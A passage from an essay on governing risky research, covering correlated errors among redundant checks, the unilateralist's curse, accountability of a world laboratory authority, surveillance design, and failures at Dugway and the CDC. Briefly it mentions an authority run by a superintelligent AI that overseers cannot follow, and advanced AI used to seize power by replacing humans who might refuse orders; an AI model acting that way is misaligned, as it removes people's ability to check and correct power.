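The published evidence favours Knight and Leveson, though their claim was narrower than many people on either side assumed. They wrote about one task and never said that voting is useless. In their data, a single program failed about 700 times in a million on average and a vote among three failed about 40 times, so voting removed about 94 per cent of the failures. But the individual failure rates imply that three independent programs would have failed together only about once in a million. An engineer who relied on independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

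In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the test with 48 AI-written programs and again found a limit to how far voting reduces failures. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, but the worst groups of three still failed 419 times per million.

These experiments could measure shared errors because failures were frequent enough to count. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show independence where failures have to be extremely rare. An agency trying to measure how often its reviewers jointly approve something catastrophic would face an extreme version of this problem. It could mix invented dangerous proposals in with real ones and record which reviewers catch them, but this would reveal only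 the mistakes that the inventor had thought of.

A partial remedy is to treat disagreement between checks as a warning. Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if their outputs differed, the signals turned red. This works because stopping a train is usually safe, as is postponing an experiment. But if both programs contain the same mistake, their outputs match and the signal stays green.

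### The unilateralist's curse

A panel requires a certain number of approvals before a project goes ahead because somebody set that rule, but often nobody has set one. If 100 laboratories each know how to make the altered virus and none can stop another, one laboratory's decision to go ahead is enough for the virus to be made.

Suppose that making the virus would do more harm than good, that all 100 laboratories want to do good, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging the matter. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is the remaining 63 per cent. For N actors who each misjudge with probability p, it is

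1 − (1 − p)^N

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the prize. The actors in its model are neither selfish nor biased, but each one's estimate of an initiative's value contains random error, and the most optimistic actor decides for everybody. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, a single actor goes ahead 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of five does so 58 per cent of the time. A historical example is Thomas Austin, who thought wild rabbits could do little harm and in 1859 had a dozen or two shipped to Australia, which many others could have done before him but had not.

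The same calculation applies to vetoes. If 100 states must all agree to a good treaty, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it bad, there is again a 63 per cent chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, although some of their vetoes surely reflect national interest more than honest misjudgement.

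Shared errors reduce risk here, although they increase it on a unanimous panel. If all 100 laboratories rely on one published assessment that has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, they all make the same decision, and the chance of disaster is 1 per cent rather than the 63 per cent that results from independent judgements. Independence protects the public when every reviewer must approve, because somebody will probably notice the danger, but it increases the risk when any actor may go ahead alone. Praise for "many independent minds" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the approval rule.

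### Remedies without a ruler

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who can act or veto alone make themselves less likely to do so. Most of the ways they suggest for following it need no central authority.

The simplest approach is for the actors to share their evidence, which may bring them to agree. But talking takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. For example, a scientist who asks whether to reveal a dangerous method by describing it to everyone who might use it has already revealed it.

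Actors who can't talk to each other can still allow for the chance that they are too optimistic. A sensible bidder at an auction asks what the prize is probably worth if nobody else was willing to pay as much. Likewise, a laboratory about to make the virus should ask how good the idea can be if 99 competent laboratories have declined. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever it estimates the value to be above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 times the standard deviation of a single estimate's error. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

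People can also keep their own opinions but agree to let one member of the group decide, and it hardly matters which one. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse would disappear if everyone let the tallest member choose. With 100 laboratories, that would reduce the chance of a mistaken go-ahead from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, the error rate of a single judge. Bostrom and colleagues prefer a majority vote because hardly anyone would accept such a rule. If 100 voters each had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the majority would almost never be wrong. When no vote is possible, an actor can imagine one and abide by the result he expects.

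Scientists have restrained risky research at least once without a law requiring it. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. The suspension held until participants at the Asilomar conference in California agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. Scientific journals later agreed to screen papers that might help someone make weapons.

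All these remedies fail with an actor who won't take part. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each cool the planet. Four promise to accept a majority vote, while the fifth plans to go ahead regardless. Deferring to national law doesn't solve this, because the nation that most favors the project will be the first to permit it. Nor do the remedies apply to people who want to cause harm, since the model covers only actors with good intentions. Someone needs the power to stop an actor who refuses every agreement, so the voluntary alternatives don't remove the case for a stronger authority.

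Bostrom and colleagues also admit that their principle does poorly when tested against history. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the war in Vietnam was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, makes this history its main objection to the principle. In defense of the principle, Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. They add that earlier societies strongly discouraged independent action, so a tendency toward it may have brought them closer to the right amount. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so that discouragement may be gone.

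Defying the majority is easier to defend when others can still reverse the result. Readers could dispute the Pentagon Papers after they were published, but nobody could recapture the rabbits once they had been released.

### How redundancy can backfire

Extra reviewers are a form of what engineers call redundancy, meaning spare or duplicate safeguards. The calculations so far assume that adding a reviewer leaves the others as careful as before. The political scientist Scott Sagan doubted this after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States hurried to put more guards around its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that more guards might produce less security, and gave three reasons.

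One reason extra checks can fail to reduce risk is that a single cause can defeat several of them at once, and adding guards can introduce such a cause. A guard who secretly works for the attackers can open a gate and switch off an alarm that all the other guards rely on. If one guard in 1,000 is such an insider, the chance that a site employs at least one is 9.5 per cent with 100 guards and 18.1 per cent with 200.

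Sagan's next reason is shirking. People check less carefully when they know that someone else will check too, as the Milstar developers did with their tape of flight data. But the shirking has to be severe to cancel the benefit of a second check. Two inspectors who each miss 10 per cent of leaks will together miss 1 per cent if they err independently. They do worse than one inspector working alone only if relying on each other makes each of them miss more than about 32 per cent.

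His last reason is overcompensation, which means people take more risks when they feel safer. If a new filter halves the chance of an escape from each experiment, but the laboratory responds by running three times as many experiments, the total risk rises by about half.

An extra check can also add risk, because it is one more thing that has to work. If an emergency shutdown needs an alarm, a telephone line, a duty officer and a valve, and each fails independently 1 per cent of the time, the shutdown fails 3.9 per cent of the time. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, gives the general formula and points out that computer networks avoid this fragility only because engineers designed them to. Adding a second valve that can close when the first one sticks makes the shutdown more reliable, but requiring the duty officer to get a second signature before closing either valve makes it less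 reliable.

Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* adds side effects to Sagan's list, including guards no longer believing that they are valued members of a team. Bunn cites interviews with guards and other sources which suggest that the effects he describes occurred at some American nuclear power plants after the regulator ordered tighter security. Interviews can't show whether the plants became less secure overall. Bunn also notes that Sagan concedes these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding more might still bring a substantial benefit.

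*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a simple computer model of a site with a growing number of guards. The model supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared causes. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is at a real plant.

High-reliability theorists are more hopeful about extra checks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations to learn why such dangerous work caused so few disasters. The people they studied put safety before output, trained constantly and watched one another's work. On a carrier's flight deck, several people follow each landing from different positions, and even a junior sailor can call it off. On this view, a well-managed organisation can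 prevent shirking and overcompensation, and people with different jobs are less likely to share a blind spot.

Sagan's own work on American nuclear weapons partly supports both sides. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the military controlled them in the Cold War less successfully than people knew, but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". He attributes the problems to the limits of organisations in general, not to incompetence.

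The Berkeley findings probably apply better to some parts of a laboratory than to others. A carrier's crew practises landings many times a day and sees at once when one goes badly. Technicians who change protective clothing every morning can learn the same way, especially if someone records the small slips. A committee that judges one possible pandemic virus every few years can't learn this way, and its members may never find out which approvals were mistakes.

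### What this settles between the positions

Defenders of distributed control have a strong case for letting many people stop dangerous work, but a weak case for letting many people start it. Even with the power to stop work, adding vetoes can't remove errors that the veto holders share.

A central authority that decides for 100 laboratories removes the unilateralist's curse, but its own mistakes can then affect all of them. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found a related effect in appointments, where the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. If any regulator has a 10 per cent chance of being incompetent, one regulator for ten regions gives a 10 per cent chance of bad regulation everywhere. Ten separate regulators make that almost impossible, but the chance that at least one region has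 a bad regulator rises to 65 per cent. Separate regulators are better for local harms, such as a chemical spill. For a virus that spreads from whichever region releases it, the relevant risk is the 65 per cent chance that at least one regulator is incompetent.

The choice between central and distributed control is less stark if the central body can forbid experiments but can't overrule a country's refusal. Suppose the central body and a national regulator each wrongly approve 1 per cent of dangerous experiments. If the central body's approval is final, 1 per cent go ahead. If both must approve and their errors are independent, only 0.01 per cent do. Each can block reckless work in that country that the other would allow. Bostrom's argument for a world authority requires only the power to forbid, so its defenders could accept this limit without giving up much of their main aim.

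Requiring unanimous approval also increases false refusals, and appeals are useful in a moderate hierarchy because they reduce these errors. Suppose an applicant refused by the unanimous panel of three, again with independent errors, can appeal to a second panel of three under the same rule. False refusals fall from 27.1 per cent to 7.3 per cent, and false approvals rise from 0.1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Each further appeal would prevent fewer false refusals than the last, and an applicant who can appeal indefinitely will eventually find a panel that wrongly approves.

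None of this, however many extra signatures are required, can reduce the risk below 2 per cent, because people who judge an experiment before it begins share some errors. Inspectors who return once the work is under way can reduce it further, because they can measure how the virus behaves instead of relying on the forecast that misled everyone. If they halt half of the wrongly approved experiments before anything escapes, the risk falls to 1 per cent.

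## Whether the top authority can be held to account

An inspector who finds air flowing the wrong way in a laboratory can halt an experiment because the laboratory has to obey. Nobody in the hierarchy can give the top authority such an order, so its mistakes last until it corrects them or until somebody outside the hierarchy, such as a court, a legislature or the voters, forces it to.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, follows Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into three parts: transparency (outsiders can see what an institution does), answerability (they can make it justify its decisions) and sanctionability (they can impose consequences if it does badly). Central banks are Rost's example of this working. Legislators and their staff economists can check whether a bank is meeting its inflation target, question its leaders and eventually replace them.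 Even if the bank publishes too little, legislators can still question and replace its leaders.

It helps that anyone can look up prices. Escapes from laboratories are much easier to hide.

### Who holds the evidence

Suppose a world laboratory authority runs every inspection and keeps the only register of escapes. If ten viruses escape in a year and it reports one, outsiders see the same figure as if only one had escaped. If the reported number falls under a new director, safety may have improved, or staff may have become better at hiding accidents. After anthrax escaped from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat for years.

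The leaders may not know the truth either. If each of four levels passes on 80 per cent of the serious incidents it hears about, only 41 per cent reach the top. Outsiders therefore need evidence that the authority doesn't handle, such as hospital records, sewage tests, or virus samples that scientists elsewhere can compare with the laboratory's own strains.

### Three auditors

Auditors could look for failures that the authority conceals. Suppose there are three auditors, and each has a 30 per cent chance of finding a given failure. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 66 per cent. If they repeat the audit independently every year, the chance that none of them ever finds a failure that lasts five years is less than 1 per cent.

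If the authority chooses all three auditors, the 66 per cent figure does not apply, because 0.3 is the average for all candidates and the authority has no reason to pick average ones. If half the candidates are thorough and find a failure with probability 0.5, and the other half are lax and find it with probability 0.1, the average is still 0.3, but three lax auditors find the failure only 27 per cent of the time. If the authority picks three loyal friends who would never report anything, the chance is zero, however many audits they carry out.

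Money can have a similar effect, because an auditor who needs the authority to renew her contract may find a failure and keep quiet. If each of the three original auditors reports only half of what they find, the chance that the failure comes out falls from 66 to 39 per cent. James Madison warned of this kind of dependence in 1788, while defending the proposed American constitution. He wrote in *Federalist 51* that if judges depended on the legislature for their pay, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal" (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2023).

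One auditor chosen by someone other than the authority brings the chance of discovery back to 30 per cent, even if the two auditors the authority picks find nothing.

### Danger as a reason for secrecy

A laboratory authority has a better excuse for secrecy than most institutions, because some of what it knows could help an attacker. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, scientists might object that a government which uses secret information to justify draconian measures is dangerously unaccountable to its citizens. He says a similar belief lay behind a real dispute in the late 1970s, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, thought secrecy allowed the nuclear establishment to "conduct business as usual".

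Officials can often separate dangerous facts from embarrassing ones. If a virus escapes from a laboratory, the position of a mutation might help someone make the virus, but the date of the escape, the number of people infected and the name of the official who approved the work would not. When one file contains both kinds of fact, a judge with a security clearance can read it in private. But if the authority alone decides which facts are dangerous, it can call the embarrassing ones dangerous too.

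### Nobody to compare and nowhere to go

Ostrom could study which police departments worked well because 80 metropolitan areas had organised policing in different ways. If one authority governed the whole world, nobody could tell whether five escapes in ten years were few or many. Bostrom fears that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. An authority could let regions meet its limits by different methods so that outsiders could compare them, but outsiders would still have nothing to compare with the authority itself.

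People can also hold a government to account by leaving it. Emigration takes workers and taxes away from a bad government and shows everyone else that something is wrong, which is why East Germany built a wall to stop it. According to the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, a world government would be dangerous because people it harmed could not "vote with their feet". It would also worsen voter ignorance, since one voter among billions has very little reason to study what the government does.

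But the freedom to leave a country also lets a laboratory avoid a safety rule by moving somewhere laxer, which defenders of central authority want to prevent. A world body that could forbid only a short list of experiments would partly reconcile that freedom with enforcing safety rules. Emigrating would still free a virologist from her country's taxes, police and censors, but not from the list.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

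In an extreme emergency, the Roman Republic could give a dictator enormous power for at most six months. His mandate was to preserve the constitution, not to change it. Rost recounts the classic case of Cincinnatus, who took office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because the dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he did not.

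Where such pressure is weak, emergency powers tend to last. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who held that governments increasingly treated the state of exception as normal during the twentieth century. The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino consider the design of emergency powers flawed because the mechanisms for ending them are weaker than those for granting them.

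It is also hard to tell when an emergency caused by a dangerous technology is over, because a published method, unlike an invading army, cannot be withdrawn. The danger might end once everyone has a cheap vaccine, but the experts best placed to judge the vaccine may work for the authority that would lose its powers. It would be safer for the powers to lapse unless an outside body votes to renew them, since those who want to keep them would then have to make the case.

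These failures also reinforce one another. Rost argues that transparency, answerability and sanctionability stop being independent checks once the overseers can't judge performance for themselves. Rost is discussing a hypothetical authority run by a superintelligent AI whose reasoning no human could follow, but a human authority with a monopoly on the evidence could cause much the same problem. Legislators would read its reports, base their questions on them, and dismiss its leaders only if the reports looked bad. This creates a common-cause failure, in which one false report would defeat all three checks.

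### Whether the authority could be the greater danger

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok, one of the critics who would rather rely on antidotes, thinks a world surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. He argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that such a state would have to hold on to power before it could do anything else, and that this need would shape its behaviour.

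A world state that watched everyone would have to suppress dissent. Tabarrok supposes that at least 15 per cent of the population would strongly resent being watched all the time, and that killing the dissenters could be a catastrophe in itself. States have killed vast numbers of people within their own borders, though he acknowledges that even the deadliest episodes did not quite reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. We can only guess how many people would resist a world state and what it would do to them.

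Tabarrok also expects a world state to enforce stagnation, because a society that doesn't change is easier to control. He argues that feudal dynasties in Europe stayed secure for centuries, until merchants and industrialists grew rich and demanded political influence. A world state might therefore use its power over technology to block harmless inventions that could enrich a rival group. This incentive is real, and it may be stronger for a world state than it was for past rulers. A world state would have no neighbours, so it wouldn't face the risk that kings did of being defeated by a neighbour who used the inventions they held back.

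Finally, Tabarrok predicts that the state would look for dangerous weapons. Part of this follows from Bostrom's own proposal, in which a global institution might keep nuclear weapons in case someone else tried to build them. The prediction that it would go on to develop new ones is more speculative, because a state without foreign enemies has less use for them, though Tabarrok points out that some of the deadliest wars have been civil wars.

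Having the power to solve a problem evidently doesn't guarantee the will to do so. Bostrom writes that with "effective global governance" an arms race is trivial to solve, because the authority simply forbids it. But existing states can already tax pollution within their borders, and many subsidise fossil fuels instead.

One reader replied that Tabarrok overstates Bostrom's position, since Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance and doesn't claim it would solve every problem. Tabarrok accepts that moderately stricter international policing of the most dangerous technologies could do some good. Their positions are closer than they first appear, and most of Tabarrok's objections apply much less to a body that can only forbid a few experiments.

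The economist Bryan Caplan is more worried about how long a bad world government could last. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and survive for a thousand or more, though he admits the figure involves guesswork (quoted in Econlib, 2008).

Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders believes in it (Econlib, 2005). While freer countries exist, the regime has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously far behind, and what those leaders see abroad can destroy their faith. A world government would have no freer countries to fear. He therefore regards movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that solves this problem of succession as the main technological one.

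The historical part of Caplan's argument has some support. The Soviet Union and China both became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. North Korea counts against it, because one family has ruled there for three generations beside a far richer and freer neighbour. Extending the argument to a world state is conjecture, since there has never been one.

The 5 per cent figure also allows for the chance that no world government ever forms. Anyone deciding whether to create one needs to know how likely it would be to turn totalitarian. If there were a 20 per cent chance of a world government forming, and all the totalitarian risk came from it, that likelihood would be 25 per cent.

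*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds a lasting totalitarian regime less likely because it would have to dominate much of the world, eliminate outside competition, and then prevent internal resistance and social change. If each step had a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all three would be 2.7 per cent. But a world authority with overwhelming force would already have completed the first two, so its chance of lasting would be 30 per cent.

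Ćirković adds that oppression might create the attackers whom surveillance is supposed to catch. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye watches Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism has radicalised a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's term for people willing to destroy civilisation. Stronger policing could then produce more such people, whose existence would justify still stronger policing.

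A novel can suggest this mechanism but can't show how common it is, and Ćirković asks for research to find out. The effect would also have to be large to outweigh effective surveillance. If surveillance caught 99 of every 100 would-be destroyers, their number would have to grow a hundredfold before as many got through as without surveillance. If it caught only half, their number would have to double. Ćirković concedes that the world might prove dangerous enough to need something like the "High-tech Panopticon".

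### Watching the watchers

Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off until a black ball appears. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government simply turns the system on, but thinks the risk may still be worth taking. A system that well-meaning people design in calm times might also prevent a worse one that frightened people would build in a crisis.

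Bostrom's main safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would all have to consent before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. This works best when the parties don't share the same errors, and it offers little protection if the authority appoints them all. Bostrom sees no fundamental technical barrier to such a system but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. His argument also doesn't require an accountable authority, since he says that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis goes, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would do.

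Peterson and colleagues compare three kinds of monitoring, including top-down and mutual monitoring. In top-down monitoring, the authority watches everybody else, which they expect to lead to abuse. Mutual monitoring, an idea they take from David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*, lets people watch the authority too. This could keep abuse in check, but it would destroy privacy, and people who see an abuse may still be unable to stop it.

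One proposal is automatic monitoring, in which a decentralised network of devices collects information but reveals it to people only if it meets criteria that everyone agreed beforehand. For example, the network might report a laboratory's DNA orders only if one matched a forbidden sequence. This would protect privacy, but the network would miss any danger that nobody had listed.

William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, developed an early automatic monitoring system called Thinthread. It filtered and encrypted data about individuals, and nobody was to decrypt the data unless a judge found probable cause to connect the person with a serious crime. The program ended just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the system that eventually replaced it lacked the filtering and encryption. This history suggests that engineers can build such protections, but that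 the protections last only as long as someone can stop the agency from removing them.

Nielsen asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged that designers have tried so little so far. Most surveillance systems have little outside oversight, seldom divide the work among people with different motives, and face no effective competition.

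Nielsen admits that the design work remains to be done, and his claim that surveillance is much more naturally a monopoly than computing makes it harder. If he is right, competition may be hard to introduce, and accountability would depend more on outside oversight. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done with all they know about people. But these organisations answer to courts and legislatures, and the companies also have rivals, so their record is little evidence of how a body without outside oversight or rivals would behave.

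### Who guards the guardians

The title of Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who joked that it was pointless to set guards over one's wife because the guards could not be trusted either. Hurwicz says Plato was more optimistic and thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight. If they do need it, every guard seems to need another guard, without end.

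Hurwicz helped found mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules people will follow out of self-interest. In this approach, the chain of guards can end once the people in it lose more by breaking the rules than by enforcing them. If hiding a failure is worth 100 to an official and the chance of exposure is 66 per cent, the official can expect to lose by hiding it when the penalty is above about 152. With the three lax auditors, the penalty would have to exceed about 370. The chain can also form a circle, in which a court watches the authority, a legislature watches the court, and the authority's inspectors watch the legislators' own laboratories.

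The top authority can't be held to account if it can cancel its own penalties, because it then faces no punishment even when it is certain to be exposed. A circle of mutual oversight fails in the same way when one member can arrest the others but they can't arrest anyone.

In *The Federalist No. 51* (Founders Online), Madison argues that dependence on the people is the main control on a government, but that experience has shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He wanted to arrange public offices so that each could check the others, with the people in each office having both the legal power and a personal motive to resist the rest. Applied to laboratories, this would mean promoting auditors for the faults they find, so that ambitious auditors have a reason to look harder.

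Madison also required that the means of defence match the danger of attack. An auditor with a good motive and a legal right of entry can't match a body that controls the police. American courts have no army either, yet presidents have usually obeyed them, partly because soldiers and officials expect it and voters may punish a president who refuses. Even overwhelming force depends on people who might refuse orders. That protection weakens if machines do the watching and arresting, as they might if someone used advanced AI to seize power. Voters are also a weaker check if the authority can see them organising. Bostrom accepts that better tools of social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion.

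### Stop, replace or reverse in time

The three positions differ on whether any outside body can stop the top authority, replace its leaders or reverse its decisions before the harm becomes permanent. A right to object is not enough to do this. In the European Union, national parliaments with at least a third of the allocated votes can make the European Commission review a proposed law, but the Commission may keep the proposal anyway. Rost describes how twelve parliaments forced such a review in 2012, over a proposed regulation on the right to collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal but attributed this to a lack of support among governments in the Council, not to the parliaments' objections.

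How fast the outside body must act depends on how easily the mistake can be undone. Suppose the authority wrongly bans a vaccine project, and outsiders need six months to discover the error, three to rule on it and one to restart the work. People may die during those ten months, but the scientists can resume. If the authority wrongly orders an air strike on a foreign laboratory, the harm is done within hours and a court that meets afterwards can only punish the authority, so a decision like that needs a second body's consent beforehand.

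Defenders of a strong central authority fear that such consent amounts to a veto, like the one the Soviet Union wanted to keep in 1946. Defenders of distributed control doubt that anyone could stop a body with overwhelming force, whatever the terms of its charter, so they conclude that nobody should create one. Advocates of a moderate hierarchy would let a majority of states, excluding the accused, stop the authority. Those states would also need to keep control of its money and police from the start, because an authority strong enough to ignore them would have little reason to hand over that control later.

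## Failures at central high-containment laboratories

Nobody has ever founded a world laboratory authority, but governments have often given one laboratory a job that several could have shared. Some of those laboratories have failed badly. These failures alone don't count against central control, because concentrating the work may have made no difference. In other cases, it may have caused the mistake, spread its effects to more people or helped someone hide it.

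Five accidents can't show how often central laboratories fail, because uneventful years don't lead to inquiries. They are better evidence of how mistakes get past the people who should catch them.

### Dugway Proving Ground

Companies that build anthrax detectors can test them on dead spores, which American laboratories could handle without the registration that live anthrax requires. Four military laboratories produced dead spores for research, but only the one at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah made them on a large scale and shipped them to outsiders, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). A single defence programme directed the shipments, so developers all over the country relied on the same source.

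Dugway made 86 batches between 2004 and 2015, tested each one and issued a "death certificate" for it. When it retested the 33 batches it still had in 2015, 17 contained live spores. In *Opening Statement*, Hassell (2015), a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the Defense Department's investigation had found that Dugway had sent live spores directly to 86 laboratories in 20 states, the District of Columbia and seven foreign countries over 12 years. Some of these laboratories had passed samples on to another 106, for a total of 192. The Army later raised the total to 194. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), a report by the audit office of Congress, counts 575 shipments.

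The count of 17 batches with live spores may be too low. The four military laboratories had made 149 batches since 2003, and 53 of them no longer existed to test. Dugway had made 86 batches, of which 33 were tested. That also leaves 53, so the missing batches were probably all Dugway's. If they contained live spores as often as the tested ones, about 27 more batches were bad. None of the 63 batches from the other three laboratories tested positive.

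A private company competing to sell the military a detection system discovered the problem when it checked its sample before using it. On 22 May 2015 it told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, that the anthrax was growing. Most recipients had seen little reason to repeat a test that the supplier had already certified.

Yet at least one had done so years earlier. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016) is the transcript of a hearing on the shipments. In it, a lawyer for the health department's inspector general describes a research facility that found live spores in a shipment from Dugway in 2007. His office concluded that Dugway had ignored its own positive test result. It sent Dugway a letter but did not fine it, because fining a federal laboratory only moves public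 money from one agency to another. Senior defence officials did not review such incidents at the time, so the warning went no further than the local command.

Dugway had other warning signs. A CDC official told the committee that staff had repeatedly found live anthrax in production runs and routinely sent those runs back for more treatment. He thought they should have concluded that the method left too little margin for error. The Army found that Dugway's leaders had blamed mishaps on outsiders or played them down in reports to headquarters. Inspectors came only every two or three years and announced their visits. They read written procedures and checked whether the laboratory was clean, but they didn't review how it made the dead spores.

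Within three days of the company's report, officials had told every known recipient of that batch to stop work. Lasting fixes took much longer. The military suspended production and shipment of dead anthrax until August 2017. By March 2018, according to GAO, it had carried out 18 of the Army's 35 institutional and scientific recommendations, and the laboratory at Dugway was still trying to regain its certification.

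No one caught anthrax. The samples contained few live spores, and Dugway had packed them securely. But 31 people began preventive treatment, and researchers working on protection against anthrax lost a main source of material for two years.

The two official inquiries differ on the cause. The first, in July 2015, found that staff appeared to have followed their own protocols correctly, as Inside Defense reported, but that the protocols were deficient. The second, in December, described a "culture of complacency" in which staff didn't always follow the rules. It named twelve people for the Army to consider holding accountable, but could not show that any one failure had caused the shipments.

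The Army also blamed too little central control. Its laboratories and the Navy's reported to four separate chains of command, each with its own procedures, and the investigators recommended uniting the commands. That would have helped only if the united command had picked a good procedure. A deputy defence secretary said that Dugway's procedures differed from those at the other sites and "didn't work", according to Military Times (2015). If all four laboratories had used Dugway's procedure, more batches would have contained live spores, and no one could have identified Dugway as the faulty laboratory by comparing it with the others. However, the laboratories were less independent than they looked. Hassell confirmed at the hearing that all of them had been working outside the range that experiments supported.

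Centralisation therefore spread this failure but probably didn't cause it. GAO reports that the Army found insufficient evidence of "a single point of failure", meaning a single cause. Dugway's certificate was, however, a single point of failure in the engineering sense for every recipient who relied on it without testing the sample.

### The coronavirus test of early 2020

The CDC's first coronavirus test shows what happens when a whole country waits for one supplier, though the test did not depend on a high-containment laboratory. The CDC customarily develops the American test for a new disease and sends it to state and local public health laboratories. The advantages are that the CDC has specialists a small state could not afford, and that results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same kit.

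One small CDC laboratory led the work on the agency's first COVID-19 test kit. HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) explains that this laboratory largely developed the kit, wrote the instructions and checked the quality of the finished product. This meant that the people checking the kit had the most reason to believe in it.

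Some of the kits didn't work. CDC scientists later concluded that one component was contaminated and another had a design fault. According to G2 Intelligence, which cites a National Public Radio report, a CDC scientist found a high failure rate during final checks on 6 February 2020, after the kits had been boxed, but the CDC still sent them out.

The public health laboratories noticed the fault within days because they had to verify the kits before using them on patients. This distributed check worked, but the laboratories had no other test to switch to.

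The law allowed universities, companies and hospitals, as well as the CDC, to develop tests. In normal times many hospital laboratories used their own tests without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In early February the government made an emergency declaration that let the FDA authorise tests faster than usual, and from then on the FDA expected laboratories to obtain its authorisation before they tested patients. Many laboratories couldn't complete the application quickly, so the declaration, which was meant to speed up testing, held back laboratories that might have replaced the faulty kit.

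Researchers on the Seattle Flu Study were already collecting nasal swabs and asked to test them for the coronavirus, but did not get permission. In late February they tested the swabs anyway and found an infected teenager who had not recently travelled, which showed that the virus was spreading locally. Critics of the conformity principle could cite this case alongside the Pentagon Papers, because a mistaken test result is much easier to correct than the release of a virus.

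The CDC had a working kit in late February, and on 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before it had ruled on their applications. The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported that the delay, which lasted about three weeks, hindered efforts to find the virus and slow its spread. Nobody can say how many deaths it caused. If infections doubled every three and a half days, as they did in some places early in the pandemic, they would grow 64-fold in three weeks. But testing doesn't stop an epidemic unless people act on the results, and Britain had a severe first wave despite having a working test in January.

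South Korea is a useful comparison because its outbreak began at almost the same time. Both countries confirmed their first case on 20 January and authorised their first test kit on 4 February, but South Korea already had several more kits on the way, and four soon followed. On 27 January, with only four known cases in the country, health officials had called representatives of more than 20 medical companies from their New Year holidays to a meeting at Seoul's railway station. The officials asked for a test immediately and promised swift approval, according to The Japan Times (2020). By late March, national laboratories and 95 others were running 15,000 to 20,000 tests a day and had completed more than 338,000.

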